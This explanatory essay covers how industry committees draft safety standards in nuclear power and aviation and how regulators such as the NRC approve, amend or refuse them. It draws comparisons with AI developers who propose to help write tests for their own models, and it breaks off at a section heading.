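# Safety standards written by industry and reviewed by outsiders: nuclear power, aviation and AI evaluation

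## Who writes a safety standard, who approves it and who checks compliance

A safety standard is a written technical specification, test method or procedure for making, testing or operating something safely. In nuclear power and aviation, committees of manufacturers, operators and other specialists write many of these standards, and government regulators decide whether to accept them. This arrangement is decades old, and some companies that build advanced AI models now want a version of it for tests of their models. It involves three easily confused jobs, which are writing a standard, approving it for use in regulation, and checking that a particular product meets it.

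### One reactor vessel, three jobs

A reactor pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds a nuclear reactor's fuel and pressurised cooling water. The South Korean manufacturer Doosan built vessels for two American reactors of the same Westinghouse design, Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and Unit 3 at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private standards body, writes the rules for building such a vessel. Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code covers the construction of nuclear components in Section III and their inspection during the plant's working life in Section XI. Borchardt (2008), in *Development and Regulatory Application of Consensus Standards by U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, put the whole Code at more than 14,000 pages. Borchardt was then the senior staff official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission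 (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants.

ASME's committees include manufacturers, installers, insurers, inspectors, distributors, regulators and end users, according to the NRC's proposed regulation *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026). They write consensus standards, which are made under rules on openness, balance of interests, voting and appeal. Borchardt reports that in 2007 more than 160 NRC staff sat on more than 300 committees at ASME and other standards bodies. NRC staff debate and vote like other members, but their participation does not commit the NRC to accept the resulting standard.

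A standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. A regulator is a government body with legal power to set and enforce requirements for an industry, and a regulation is a binding requirement that it issues under that power. The NRC makes the Code binding through incorporation by reference, which means that it names a particular edition in a regulation and the ASME text becomes law without the agency copying it out. In July 2026, *Codes and standards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed Section III editions from 1963 to 2021. The NRC's *ASME Code Case Regulatory Guide 1.84, Rev 40* explains that the agency applies the Code's Class 1 requirements to every component of the boundary that holds in the reactor's coolant, which includes the vessel.

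The NRC also attaches conditions where it disagrees with the committee. One condition, headed "Independence of inspection", bars companies from using an exception to a quality assurance standard that the Code allowed in its 1995 to 2009 editions.

Most standards never become law in this way. The NRC identified about 4,000 codes and standards across its documents, but its regulations mandated only about 20 consensus standards, according to Reuland (2009), *An Introduction to the Preparation of ANSI/ANS Standards and Their Role*, a primer for committee members at the American Nuclear Society. Many of the others appear in guidance, which is a regulator's published advice on how to meet its rules. For example, an NRC regulatory guide can endorse a standard as one acceptable method, but a company may use another method if it can demonstrate equivalent protection. Only regulations, orders and licences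 are directly enforceable, but a standard can bind a single plant if the owner has committed to follow it in the plant's licence.

That leaves the vessel itself, which may or may not match the document. OMB (2016), the Office of Management and Budget at the White House, uses the term "conformity assessment" for the job of checking, and includes in it everything from laboratory tests to a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms. For a reactor vessel there are several layers:

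- ASME decides which manufacturers may use its mark. ASME's *Certificate of Authorization* for Doosan allows the company to stamp its work, on the condition that anything with the stamp strictly follows the Code.
- An Authorized Nuclear Inspector, who works for an outside inspection agency (often an insurer), signs the manufacturer's data reports. The NRC expects to find those signatures in the final documents for the structures inside the vessel, where the Code applies to them.
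- The NRC sends its own inspectors to the factory. After five days at Doosan's plant in Changwon, the NRC (2009) sent the company a notice of nonconformance, a formal finding that a supplier has not met a requirement.

On a later visit, NRC inspectors examined Doosan's work on the VC Summer vessel. They also followed up on problems with the welds joining the Vogtle vessel's nozzles to the short pipes that connect them to the rest of the system. Bad welds result from poor workmanship or supervision as often as from a poorly drafted standard, and reviewing the standard does not reveal them.

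The NRC also checks the plant as a whole. At Vogtle Unit 4, the owner's operating company could start the reactor only after the NRC had found that the unit met every acceptance criterion in its licence.

For the vessel, a mixed private committee wrote the standard, a government agency approved it, and private and public inspectors checked compliance. Other combinations are possible. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, writes technical guidance with no duty to balance interests, and Reuland notes that the NRC often approves such documents for the same role as a consensus standard. A government agency can also write a standard for its own use, which OMB calls a "government-unique" standard.

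| Job | Industry | Government | Independent or mixed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A trade association drafts technical guidance | An agency writes a government-unique standard | An ASME committee drafts the Code |
| Approving | A buyer puts a standard into a supplier's contract | The NRC names an edition in a regulation | The American National Standards Institute recognises a document as a national standard |
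| Checking | A manufacturer declares that its own product conforms | NRC inspectors visit the factory | An Authorized Nuclear Inspector signs the data report |

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, checks whether a committee followed fair procedures, but its approval gives a document no legal force. ASME fits the right-hand column only loosely, since many of the people who write the Code come from companies that must follow it.

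### What US law asks of agencies

US law discourages federal agencies from writing their own technical standards. The main statute is the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, published in full by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Section 12(d) directs agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out policy objectives that the agencies set. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and must help draft standards when this serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget. An agency may decline to use a consensus standard if using it would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". Its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which reports to Congress each year on the explanations it receives.

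The policy predates the Act, which largely wrote into law what OMB already asked of agencies in Circular A-119. The circular, which OMB revised in 2016, defines terms that the Act leaves open, most importantly "impractical". Under OMB's broad definition, a standard is impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's regulatory needs, if it would be infeasible, inadequate or ineffectual, or if it would be more burdensome or less useful than another standard. An agency that finds a consensus standard too weak therefore has clear grounds to refuse it. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency can write its own, use another kind of standard or ask a standards body to develop one.

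Under the circular, agencies also retain the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and to set the level of protection. In principle, then, a committee can work out how to X-ray a weld while the regulator decides how safe the vessel has to be. OMB similarly advises agencies that mainly empirical measurement and test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective factors.

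Test methods are hard to separate from judgements about risk in practice. A standard for inspecting welds usually sets the largest flaw that may stay in the metal, and choosing that limit is partly a judgement about risk. An agency that adopts the whole standard as a test method also adopts that judgement.

When a consensus body is likely to finish a practical standard in time, OMB tells agencies not to develop their own, but to join the committee's work or at least monitor it. This avoids duplication, but it also gives whoever starts drafting early some influence over the standard the agency later considers.

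The NRC is an independent agency and, according to Borchardt, complies with the Act voluntarily. This suggests that the legal duty only partly explains why it relies on ASME. Its practical reasons for doing so are much the same as those people give for industry drafting in general.

### Why industry drafts, and why that is a worry

The case for letting industry write the standards rests on knowledge, cost and speed. People who design, weld and inspect vessels for a living know things about them that a government office would struggle to learn second-hand, and Borchardt gives their range of expertise as one reason the NRC uses their standards. Using them also saves the agency the cost of producing thousands of pages of comparable detail itself. Speed is the weakest of the three arguments. ASME now publishes a new edition of the Code every two years, which is quick compared with federal rulemaking.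 ASME's *Rules for Construction of Nuclear Facility Components* (2023) came out on 1 July 2023, and the NRC did not propose to adopt that edition until 27 February 2026. But Reuland concedes that the consensus process is itself time-consuming. Committees also tend to work on what their members are building. In 2008 the Code's rules for high-temperature components, which designers of gas-cooled reactors needed, had not been updated recently, and the last US plant that Borchardt mentions as having used them had closed in 1989.

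The basic worry is that the people who draft a strict standard also bear its cost. If a committee requires an extra inspection, plant owners pay for the inspectors and perhaps for a longer shutdown, while most of the benefit goes to people who live nearby and have no seat on the committee. Even an engineer acting in good faith may come to think a rule excessive if he deals with its costs every day and rarely sees the accident it prevents. The problem is more serious when an industry acts to steer the rules away from the public interest, which is known as regulatory capture.

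The NRC's 2026 proposal contains an example of how hard it is to tell self-interest from expertise. It concerns mechanical clamps, which workers can fasten around a damaged pipe. Earlier editions of the Code prohibited the clamps on Class 1 piping, on piping that forms part of the containment boundary, on pipes larger than two inches that run above 200°F or 275 pounds per square inch, and on any pipe larger than six inches. ASME removed these limits in the 2023 edition, but the NRC proposes to keep all four.

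To some extent, this is a case of an industry committee loosening a rule and a regulator catching it. However, for two of the limits (containment piping and large pipes), ASME was relying on exceptions that the NRC itself had granted. The NRC replied that it had approved particular clamps in particular places, and that clamps on many joints at once could weaken a whole system. That disagreement is about engineering, and it would be a stretch to infer a motive from it.

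Elsewhere in the same proposal, the NRC accepts an ASME rule that it rejected in 2002. In the late 1990s, ASME began letting some inspection personnel renew their certification every five years instead of every three, but the NRC insisted on three. ASME sent the NRC evidence from hands-on training, other industries and other countries in August 2024, and the NRC now agrees that renewal every five years is enough. The committee's looser rule seems to have been reasonable, at least once training had improved.

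A looser standard is therefore weak evidence of self-dealing on its own. To judge whether self-dealing occurred, the regulator needs staff who understand clamps and ultrasonic testing about as well as the committee does. It also needs the legal power to reject the standard. The NRC has both. Industry drafting looks much riskier where the approver cannot check the drafter's claims.

The developers of advanced AI models are in a somewhat similar position to the vessel makers. They know more about their models than anyone else, any strict test would cost them money and delay them, and some of them are proposing to help write the tests. Whether that is a good idea depends a great deal on who would approve the tests and who would check the results.

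## How an industry committee drafts a standard

In the United States, a document counts as a consensus standard if the committee that wrote it followed the right procedure, however strict or lax the document is. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) sets the minimum rules for that procedure in its Essential Requirements, which bind every standards body it accredits, including ASME.

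ASME's *Consensus Process for Standards Development* (2024), a training course for committee members, defines consensus as substantial agreement among the parties that a standard directly and materially affects. Substantial agreement requires more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it.

### The ANSI rules

ANSI's main requirements are these:

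- Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. A standards body cannot make voting conditional on membership of an organisation, set undue financial barriers or unreasonably restrict votes to people with certain technical qualifications.
- Committees should have a balance of interests. By the usual test, no interest category has more than one-third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety, or a majority on any other committee.
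- The standards body must announce each proposal for public comment, and announce it again if the substance changes.
- The body must state in advance how it will determine consensus. ANSI's example is that a majority of members cast a vote and at least two-thirds of those voting approve, leaving out abstentions.
- The body must try to resolve any objection that relates to the proposal, and must give the objector a written answer with reasons. It reports unresolved objections to the whole committee, whose members can then change their votes.
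- Interested parties can appeal if a procedural failure has harmed them, but the burden of proof is on them.

A committee that exceeds the one-third limit has to look for members from other groups, but ANSI does not require it to stop work. An earlier edition of ASME's procedures (ASME, 2015) let one category exceed a third of a safety committee if the other categories and a supervisory board approved.

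The limit also applies to each category separately. ASME's examples of categories are manufacturers, installers, designers, owners, regulators, insurers and inspectors, and a "general interest" group. The first four often stand to gain from the same cheaper rule, and together they could fill a committee without any of them exceeding a third. ANSI forbids bodies to create categories solely to get around the balance rule. But owners and vessel makers have different interests, starting with the price of the vessel, so separating them doesn't necessarily break that rule. ANSI also suggests categories for labour, consumers and the directly affected public, none of which is among ASME's examples.

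Appeals offer limited help to someone who thinks the committee got the engineering wrong, because ANSI considers a technical dispute only to check whether the objector received due process.

### One change, from request to publication

Alloy 617 is a metal made mainly of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum. Designers of very hot gas-cooled reactors wanted it for heat exchangers, but the ASME Code allowed only five materials in high-temperature nuclear components. *Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Cases and Technical Bases* (Wright, 2021) describes the effort to add Alloy 617 as the sixth. Wright managed the project at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

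According to Wright, ASME's committees generally do not act on a new material until a vendor tells them it is needed. In this case, the French nuclear company AREVA did so in a letter, which started the process. This practice is sensible, since qualifying a metal that nobody plans to use would waste a lot of people's time, but it also gives companies some control over the agenda before anyone has drafted a rule.

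The next step was to collect data on creep, the slow change in shape of hot metal under load, which can take years to measure. For non-nuclear vessels, the Code accepts 10,000 hours of creep-rupture data as support for 100,000 hours of service. For high-temperature nuclear components, it limits extrapolation to a factor of three to five. At a factor of three, 100,000 hours of service requires about 33,000 hours of data, or 3.75 years, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020).

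The project team then divided the draft into seven records by topic, plus an eighth for the whole proposal, so that specialists could vote on the parts they understood. The record on allowable stresses had to pass these groups:

1. A working group on allowable stress criteria.
2. A subgroup on high-temperature design.
3. Two subgroups voting at the same time, one on high-temperature reactors and one on materials and fabrication.
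4. Two subgroups on nonferrous alloys and the strength of welds, which belong to the part of the Code that covers materials.
5. The main committee for materials.

The main committee for nuclear construction could vote on the complete proposal only after the seven records had passed their lower committees. *Updated Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Case* (Wright, 2018) reports that by September 2018 six groups had approved the stress record, but the charts designers use to prevent buckling had only verbal approval from their first working group.

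The balloting caught at least one plain error. In a table of allowable stresses, someone had swapped the values for 1 hour and 10 hours at certain temperatures, and the team corrected them. The draft also took some of its stress limits from an existing Code table of uncertain origin, and those limits were inconsistent with the newer and larger data set. After discussing this with the subgroup on nonferrous alloys, the team kept the old values pending a complete analysis.

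Besides putting a proposal to a committee vote, ASME opens it to public comment for 30, 45 or 60 days, which can happen during the vote. A supervisory board then checks that the committee followed its procedures, though board members may also raise a danger to the public. ASME usually sends its standards to ANSI, with a list of the committee's members and how each voted.

The Alloy 617 rules came out as a Code Case, a separate document that, according to ASME, permits an alternative to the Code's ordinary rules. A Code Case can be used sooner than a change to the Code's text. Argonne National Laboratory's *ASME Code Revisions to Incorporate 316H and Alloy 617 Viscoplastic Constitutive Models* (2022) describes two later proposals due for approval in the same month. The change to the Code's text had to wait for the 2023 edition, while the revision to the Alloy 617 case would be available immediately.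 Regulators can still attach their own conditions to both the Code and Code Cases.

Alloy 617 received final approval for use at high temperatures in the fall of 2019, after three years of balloting. The project took 12 years and cost the Department of Energy $15 million. This complicates the argument that industry drafting saves the government money. The NRC did not have to write the rules, but the Department of Energy paid for much of the evidence behind them, and a national laboratory scientist chaired the ASME task group.

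### How a minority loses

ASME's voting rules allow a committee to approve a change without unanimous agreement, though committees may well try for it and Idaho National Laboratory describes it as required. On the first ballot, which lasts four to six weeks, a proposal passes only if nobody disapproves. If someone disapproves and gives reasons, the committee must respond and try to resolve the objection. It can then hold a recirculation ballot, in which members see the remaining objections and may change their votes. At this stage the proposal needs two-thirds approval and votes in favour from more than half of the whole committee.

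In a hypothetical example, a 36-member committee considers a proposal to inspect certain welds half as often. All the numbers are invented, but the committee's size is realistic. ACHR News' *ASME BPV Code Set to Incorporate 42 Changes in 2019* quotes an ASME official who said the standards committees have 30 to 40 members each.

On the first ballot, 27 members approve, 8 disapprove and 1 abstains. The objectors are all four insurers and inspectors, both regulators and two of the three general-interest members. They argue that cracks could grow too large between inspections. The sponsors reply with data from operating plants and add a requirement for one extra inspection when a weld is new. They put the revised text out for public comment again, and one general-interest member changes sides. The recirculation ballot looks like this:

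| Interest category (invented ballot) | Seats | Approve | Disapprove | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturers | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Designers | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Installers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurers and inspectors | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Regulators | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| General interest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 7 | 1 |

The proposal needs 24 of 36 votes and passes with 28, or 78%, even though every member who inspects the welds or regulates the plant votes against it.

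No category comes close to the limit of 12 seats, but owners, manufacturers, designers and installers have 27 seats between them. If 24 of those 27 members agree, they can pass a proposal without votes from anyone else. To block a proposal, the other nine members need at least four industry members to join them. An abstention has the same effect on the count as a vote against, because ASME includes abstaining members in the total. ASME removes members who declare a conflict of interest from the total, which slightly lowers the number of votes needed.

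Nobody in this example has broken a rule, though companies have abused standards committees in other cases, such as Hydrolevel and Allied Tube, which reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s. The majority may even be right about the welds. The losing side gets a written answer, a right to appeal and a record of its objection.

### Aviation software and nuclear industry guidance

RTCA, a private non-profit body founded in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, drafts standards for aircraft electronics less formally. A special committee starts work from written terms of reference, often because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, needs a document on the subject. Members generally work towards agreement through discussion, without ASME's category-by-category arithmetic. They circulate the finished draft for a last round of comments, then send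 it to RTCA's programme management committee for approval.

RTCA's best-known standard is probably DO-178C, which covers software on aircraft. An RTCA special committee wrote it between 2005 and 2011 with a working group from EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart. Manufacturers, software suppliers and regulators from both sides of the Atlantic took part. RTCA was a federal advisory committee until 2018, so federal law required open meetings and a fairly balanced membership, though it did not set a numerical limit like ANSI's one-third.

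DO-178C sorts software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the developer must meet 71 objectives for planning, design, testing and record-keeping. The number falls to 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Level E covers software that has no effect on safety, and it has no objectives.

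The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. One test makes both conditions true, so the warning should sound. A second test changes only the altitude and a third changes only the landing gear, and the warning should stay silent in both.

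DO-178C relies on evidence of how carefully people wrote and tested the software rather than on a maximum failure rate, partly because engineers lack a trusted way to measure very small probabilities of software failure. The committee therefore had to decide how much care is enough for a system that could bring down an aircraft, and the companies that would pay for the testing helped make that decision.

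The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) has no balance rule to follow. Staff from its member companies usually draft the guidance in task forces, and NEI then submits it to the NRC for endorsement. NRC staff often discuss drafts with the industry at public meetings, but outsiders have no vote and NEI does not have to answer them in writing.

Drafting can be very fast. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for an extreme event that cuts off their normal power and cooling. NEI drafted guidance, NEI 12-06, on using portable pumps and generators to keep the fuel cool, and the NRC endorsed it that August with some clarifications. The process took five months from order to endorsement, compared with three years of balloting for Alloy 617, but the two jobs were very different and the NRC's order had given the industry a deadline.

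NEI 12-06 also sets a general rule that a site should keep one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors. The companies that had to buy the equipment drafted that rule. On an ASME committee, an insurer who thought one spare too few could have voted against the rule and forced a reply. With NEI guidance, the NRC has to raise nearly all such objections in its own review.

### The American Petroleum Institute

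The American Petroleum Institute (API) both lobbies for the US oil and gas industry and writes its technical standards. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate, and it published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

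The commission concluded that API's lobbying had compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards. It said API regularly resisted government rules that would have made drilling safer but more expensive. Some people in the industry told the commission that API's standards had moved from best practice towards what almost every operator could easily meet. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had relied on API's standards when it wrote its own rules, so any weakness in them passed into federal regulation.

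Most of this is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that a weak API standard caused the blowout. The commission traced the immediate causes to a series of mistakes by BP, which owned most of the well, and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. One of these mistakes did involve a gap in standards. Before the blowout, the crew misread a negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The commission found that neither federal regulations nor the industry's written protocols explained how to run the test or interpret its results. A balance rule for the committee would not have helped unless someone had put the test on its agenda.

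The commission recommended that the industry set up its own safety institute, separate from API and similar to the one that nuclear operators created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety, which promotes safety management and outside audits, but placed it within API. API argued that its standards work was separate from its lobbying and pointed out that ANSI had accredited its procedures. It also strengthened some documents. In 2012, for example, it replaced its recommended practice on blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency, with a full standard.

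The accreditation API points to means that its committees, unlike NEI's task forces, work under ANSI's rules on balance and objections. But those rules were already in place when the commission found API's standards inadequate. Accreditation governs how a committee handles the proposals it receives, but it does little when the organisation would rather not have a costly rule at all.

### Are private standards weaker?

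A single disaster is a poor guide to whether private standards are usually weaker than public ones. The political scientist Ross Cheit studied the question more systematically in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990). He chose four subjects on which a private body and a federal agency had both written standards: grain elevators, wood stoves, gas space heaters and aviation fire safety. He traced how each standard came about and compared the results.

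Cheit found that private standards were not reliably lax and public ones not reliably strict, contrary to the common assumption. For wood stoves, Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, had a detailed standard for the safety of the stove itself, while the Consumer Product Safety Commission only required manufacturers to provide labels and safety information. In grain elevators, by contrast, where dust can explode, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required employers to act when dust built up to an eighth of an inch in critical areas. The private standard, from the National Fire Protection Association, was much less specific about cleaning.

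The private bodies did somewhat better on practicality. Their committees knew the equipment and revisited their standards regularly, so they could correct a requirement that was not working. The agencies were more likely to act once, often after an accident, and then found their rules hard to revise. A standard may be practical partly because it requires less of the industry, so Cheit's case histories are more informative than a simple score.

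Cheit's four pairs are enough to disprove the claim that private standards are always weaker, since one good counterexample would do that, but they are too few to show reliably how often private standards are weaker. If private standards were weaker three times out of four, four pairs chosen at random would still include at least two exceptions about a quarter of the time. Cheit's pairs were also not a random sample, because he needed subjects on which both sectors had been active. In all four, the private committee therefore worked in a field where a federal agency could write its own rule, which may have made the committee more careful than it would otherwise have been.

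## How regulators accept, amend or refuse an industry standard

A committee has more reason to draft carefully if it knows a regulator will sometimes overrule it. An ASME ballot produces a document with no legal force. The regulator then decides whether to make it law, recommend it, change it or reject it.

### Four responses and their legal effects

US regulators respond to an industry standard in four main ways:

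- Incorporation by reference makes a standard law, so a plant owner who ignores an applicable clause of an adopted ASME edition is breaking a federal rule.
- Endorsement in guidance leaves companies free to propose another method, but a company that follows the endorsed document can expect the regulator to accept the result.
- Acceptance with conditions approves a document except for the parts that the regulator deletes, rewrites or adds to. Conditions in a regulation are binding, while conditions in a guide limit what the regulator has agreed to accept.
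- Refusal leaves a document without any regulatory standing. A company that wants to rely on it has to persuade the regulator of its merits case by case.

These categories overlap. The NRC lists accepted Code Cases in regulatory guides and incorporates those guides by reference into its regulations, but most Code Cases remain optional. It keeps a separate guide to Code Cases it has not approved for general use.

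A document may lack an endorsement because the NRC had no need for it, rather than because it failed a review. The NRC's (2016) revised internal policy on standards, Management Directive 6.5, limits endorsement to standards that meet a demonstrated regulatory need. It also allows staff to choose a document from NEI, a trade association, over a consensus standard if the NEI document expresses the guidance better. ASME's balanced committees therefore don't guarantee its standards preference over NEI's documents.

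The directive defines "endorse" more narrowly than most people do, as showing a preference for a standard. NRC staff can also "approve" a standard "for use" without preferring it, or "reference" it only for information. Counting every citation as an endorsement would therefore greatly overstate how much the NRC had approved. *NRC Participation in the Development and Use of Consensus Standards* (Reyes, 2018) gives figures for fiscal year 2018, when the NRC revised ten regulatory guides and issued two new ones. The NRC endorsed three ASME standards and referenced three. It endorsed one document from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and referenced six, and it endorsed one from NEI and referenced three. Across all organisations, the counts of endorsed and referenced documents add up to 81, more than half of them from the National Fire Protection Association.

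### Why regulators approve a dated edition

Federal rules limit incorporation by reference to the edition that an agency names, so later revisions do not become law until the agency adopts them. Without this limit, members of an ASME committee could vote to change their own employers' legal duties before the public had a chance to raise objections with the government.

The NRC's *Industry Codes and Standards; Amended Requirements* (2008), a final rule that adopted the 2004 Edition of the Code, gives an example of how much a revision can matter. The 1995 Edition had required owners to carry out a hydrostatic test, which puts a system under water pressure, after certain repairs. Owners said the test was a significant hardship, so ASME offered to let them do a simpler leak test if they also examined the repaired weld by a nondestructive method such as ultrasound. ASME included this substitute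 in the 2001 Edition, but in the 2003 Addenda it dropped the examination and kept only the leak test.

The NRC adopted the 2003 Addenda in October 2004 without restoring the examination. In the 2008 rule, it conceded that it had "neglected" to do so and made the examination compulsory again. Progress Energy, a utility, objected that both pressure tests prove only that a pipe does not leak, so replacing one with the other was no reason to require an examination of the weld's structure. The NRC replied that some older plants had never had to examine the inside of certain welds, so a repaired weld there might never be checked for strength.

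Approving one edition at a time gave the NRC a chance to stop this change, but its staff overlooked the change in 2004. They proposed a correction in April 2007, and the examination became compulsory again in October 2008. Approving each edition separately is also slow. The NRC adopted the 2021 Edition only in August 2024, through *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions* (2024). The agency can save time by handling uncontroversial material separately, as it did in *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025), a proposal to approve a batch of Code Cases exactly as ASME wrote them.

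### How the NRC changed the rules for reactor vessel heads

Section 50.55a of the NRC's regulations lists the approved editions of the ASME Code, followed by the agency's conditions on the Code. A condition can tighten the Code or relax it where the NRC thinks it is too strict. Since 1999, the agency's commissioners have required staff to identify any part of a consensus standard they leave out and justify the omission, which makes accepting a clause somewhat easier than rejecting it.

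Some of the most detailed conditions concern the head of a reactor vessel, its removable steel lid. In a pressurised water reactor, tubes called nozzles pass through the head and are welded to it. Many of them hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. Hot reactor water can slowly crack Alloy 600, the nickel alloy in many older nozzles, and the boric acid in leaking water can then corrode the head. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that a leak had corroded a cavity through the head's thick carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant.

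At the time, the ASME Code required only a visual check for leaks, which inspectors could do with the insulation still on the reactor vessel head. An NRC task force recommended that the agency encourage ASME to require better inspections, or else change the regulations itself. In February 2003, the NRC ordered plants to carry out stricter inspections in the meantime. Its staff expected no new ASME rules in 2004 and asked to turn the order into a regulation, but the commissioners chose to consider a forthcoming ASME Code Case instead.

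ASME approved Code Case N-729-1 in March 2006. It required owners to look for boric acid deposits on the bare metal of the reactor vessel head and to examine the nozzles periodically for cracks, using ultrasound, electrical currents or dye. The time between crack examinations was measured in "re-inspection years", which adjust for the head's temperature because hotter heads crack sooner. Note 9 to the main table gave owners a way to extend the interval to 3.0 re-inspection years.

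The NRC struck out Note 9. The case for the longer interval relied on a probabilistic model in which essentially no head would crack before it reached four "effective degradation years", a measure of age that also depends on temperature. Many of the heads that ran at lower temperatures would not reach four for another 15 to 30 years, so on this assumption they would stay almost free of cracks until then. But one US plant had already found cracks at about two. The NRC argued that a few more cracks in the cooler heads could significantly change the model's results and remove the justification for the longer interval.

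Two commenters pointed out that federal law tells agencies to use consensus standards. One added that the NRC should not impose its objections because the ASME committee had already considered them and found them "without technical merit". The NRC replied that the committee's reasoning implied that a leak was acceptable if it was unlikely to eject a nozzle or seriously weaken the head, whereas the agency wanted an extremely low probability of any leak. The dispute was largely about how much risk to accept. The White House circular on standards leaves that decision to the agency, so the committee's vote could not settle it.

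The NRC also reviewed several other parts of the Code Case:

| Subject | ASME's Code Case | NRC's decision in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks through a nozzle weld | Owners look for deposits on top of the head | Owners must also check for a leak path through the weld |
| Examining a smaller area of a nozzle | Owners can justify this by their own analysis | The NRC must approve it |
| Heads with crack-resistant alloys | Owners examine nozzles every 10 years after the first 10 | The NRC proposed a limit of seven years, then accepted ten |

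The rule on smaller areas would have let owners approve their own exceptions, which the NRC described as "essentially usurping NRC's authority". The NRC had already rejected some owners' probabilistic analyses under the 2003 order, but the Code Case would have let those owners accept the same analyses without outside approval.

On other points the industry changed the NRC's mind. The agency had proposed a surface examination of every nozzle weld, but the welds were hard to reach and workers would have been exposed to radiation. The final rule also allowed an ultrasonic check. The NRC accepted the ten-year interval for resistant alloys after considering the comments and ongoing research at two national laboratories. It expected that research to reveal any problem in time.

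The NRC was less flexible about heads in which an owner had already found this kind of cracking. Industry commenters wanted to calculate the next inspection date from the crack's expected growth, but the NRC required an examination at every refuelling outage. At least nine plants had found flaws at the first outage after the one that revealed the problem. At one plant, at least four new flaws had grown more than halfway through the wall within one operating cycle.

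The final rule came out in September 2008, five and a half years after the first order. If the NRC had not had the power to issue that order, plants could have spent those years under the inspection rules that had failed at Davis-Besse. ASME has since revised the Code Case several times. According to the NRC, the regulation had five numbered conditions on the 2006 version and three on the version adopted in 2017. ASME may have accepted some of the agency's objections, or the NRC may have dropped them. The eCFR now lists a version that ASME approved on 3 March 2016, and the regulation still places conditions on it.

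Conditions cost plant owners money, and the NRC is under political pressure to reduce such costs. In July 2026, it responded to a presidential order by proposing a 553-page overhaul of its reactor regulations, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The agency has separately proposed adopting the 2023 ASME Code, and it has described that proposal as deregulatory too.

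### Regulators on the drafting committee

The NRC's review of an ASME edition starts before the edition exists. The NRC's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2015-2017 Code Editions Incorporation by Reference* (2020) describes a three-step process. NRC staff take part in the ASME committees' technical debates, then discuss the changes with other NRC specialists. Finally, NRC managers approve a position.

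NRC representatives vote like other committee members, and Management Directive 6.5 lets them serve as committee officers. They have to express views consistent with the agency's position, or use their own judgement if the agency has none. The NRC also expects them to raise problems and try to resolve them before the final vote.

One objection is that this blurs drafting and review. An engineer who has spent years negotiating a clause may find it hard to call it inadequate afterwards. The engineer's NRC colleagues may also depend on that person to explain the clause, and so hear mainly the committee's side. Keeping committee representatives apart from the staff who prepare an endorsement would be one safeguard, but the directive recommends closer coordination between them, on the grounds that it could reduce the need for conditions. Fewer conditions might mean that the standards have improved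 or that the regulator has become more accommodating.

Reyes told a forum on standards that having NRC staff on a committee is "the most effective step" towards endorsement. This is useful advice for a standards body, but it also gives the body a reason to want NRC staff involved even if they do little to improve the document.

The industry has made nearly the opposite complaint, that the NRC takes part in a committee and then doesn't respect the outcome. In 2005, ASME approved another Code Case, N-722, which described visual inspections of Alloy 600 welds but did not require them. When the NRC did require them, the utility Southern Nuclear objected that the agency was in effect writing its own code, despite having a vote on ASME's committees. The NRC answered that its legal duty to protect the public did not depend on the committee's decision.

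The main argument for NRC staff taking part in standards committees is that they can catch faults early. A committee can correct a draft by editing it, but correcting a published standard by regulation requires a proposal, a comment period and written answers to the comments. For N-729-1, this took 17 months. Staff on the committee also learn why a clause exists, which should make the NRC's later review better informed.

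The published record gives this argument mixed support. Taking part in the committee's work on N-729-1 did not stop the NRC from disagreeing in public, which counts against the idea that committee work captures the agency. But the early warnings did not persuade the committee. NRC staff also missed some faults until after publication. For example, an equation for assessing cracked nozzles in the 2004 Edition had an exponent of -22 instead of -2.2. The NRC proposed a condition to correct it and withdrew the condition once ASME had published a correction. However, a fault that staff fix in committee never reaches a federal rule, so these documents probably understate the benefits of taking part.

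### A refusal over one word

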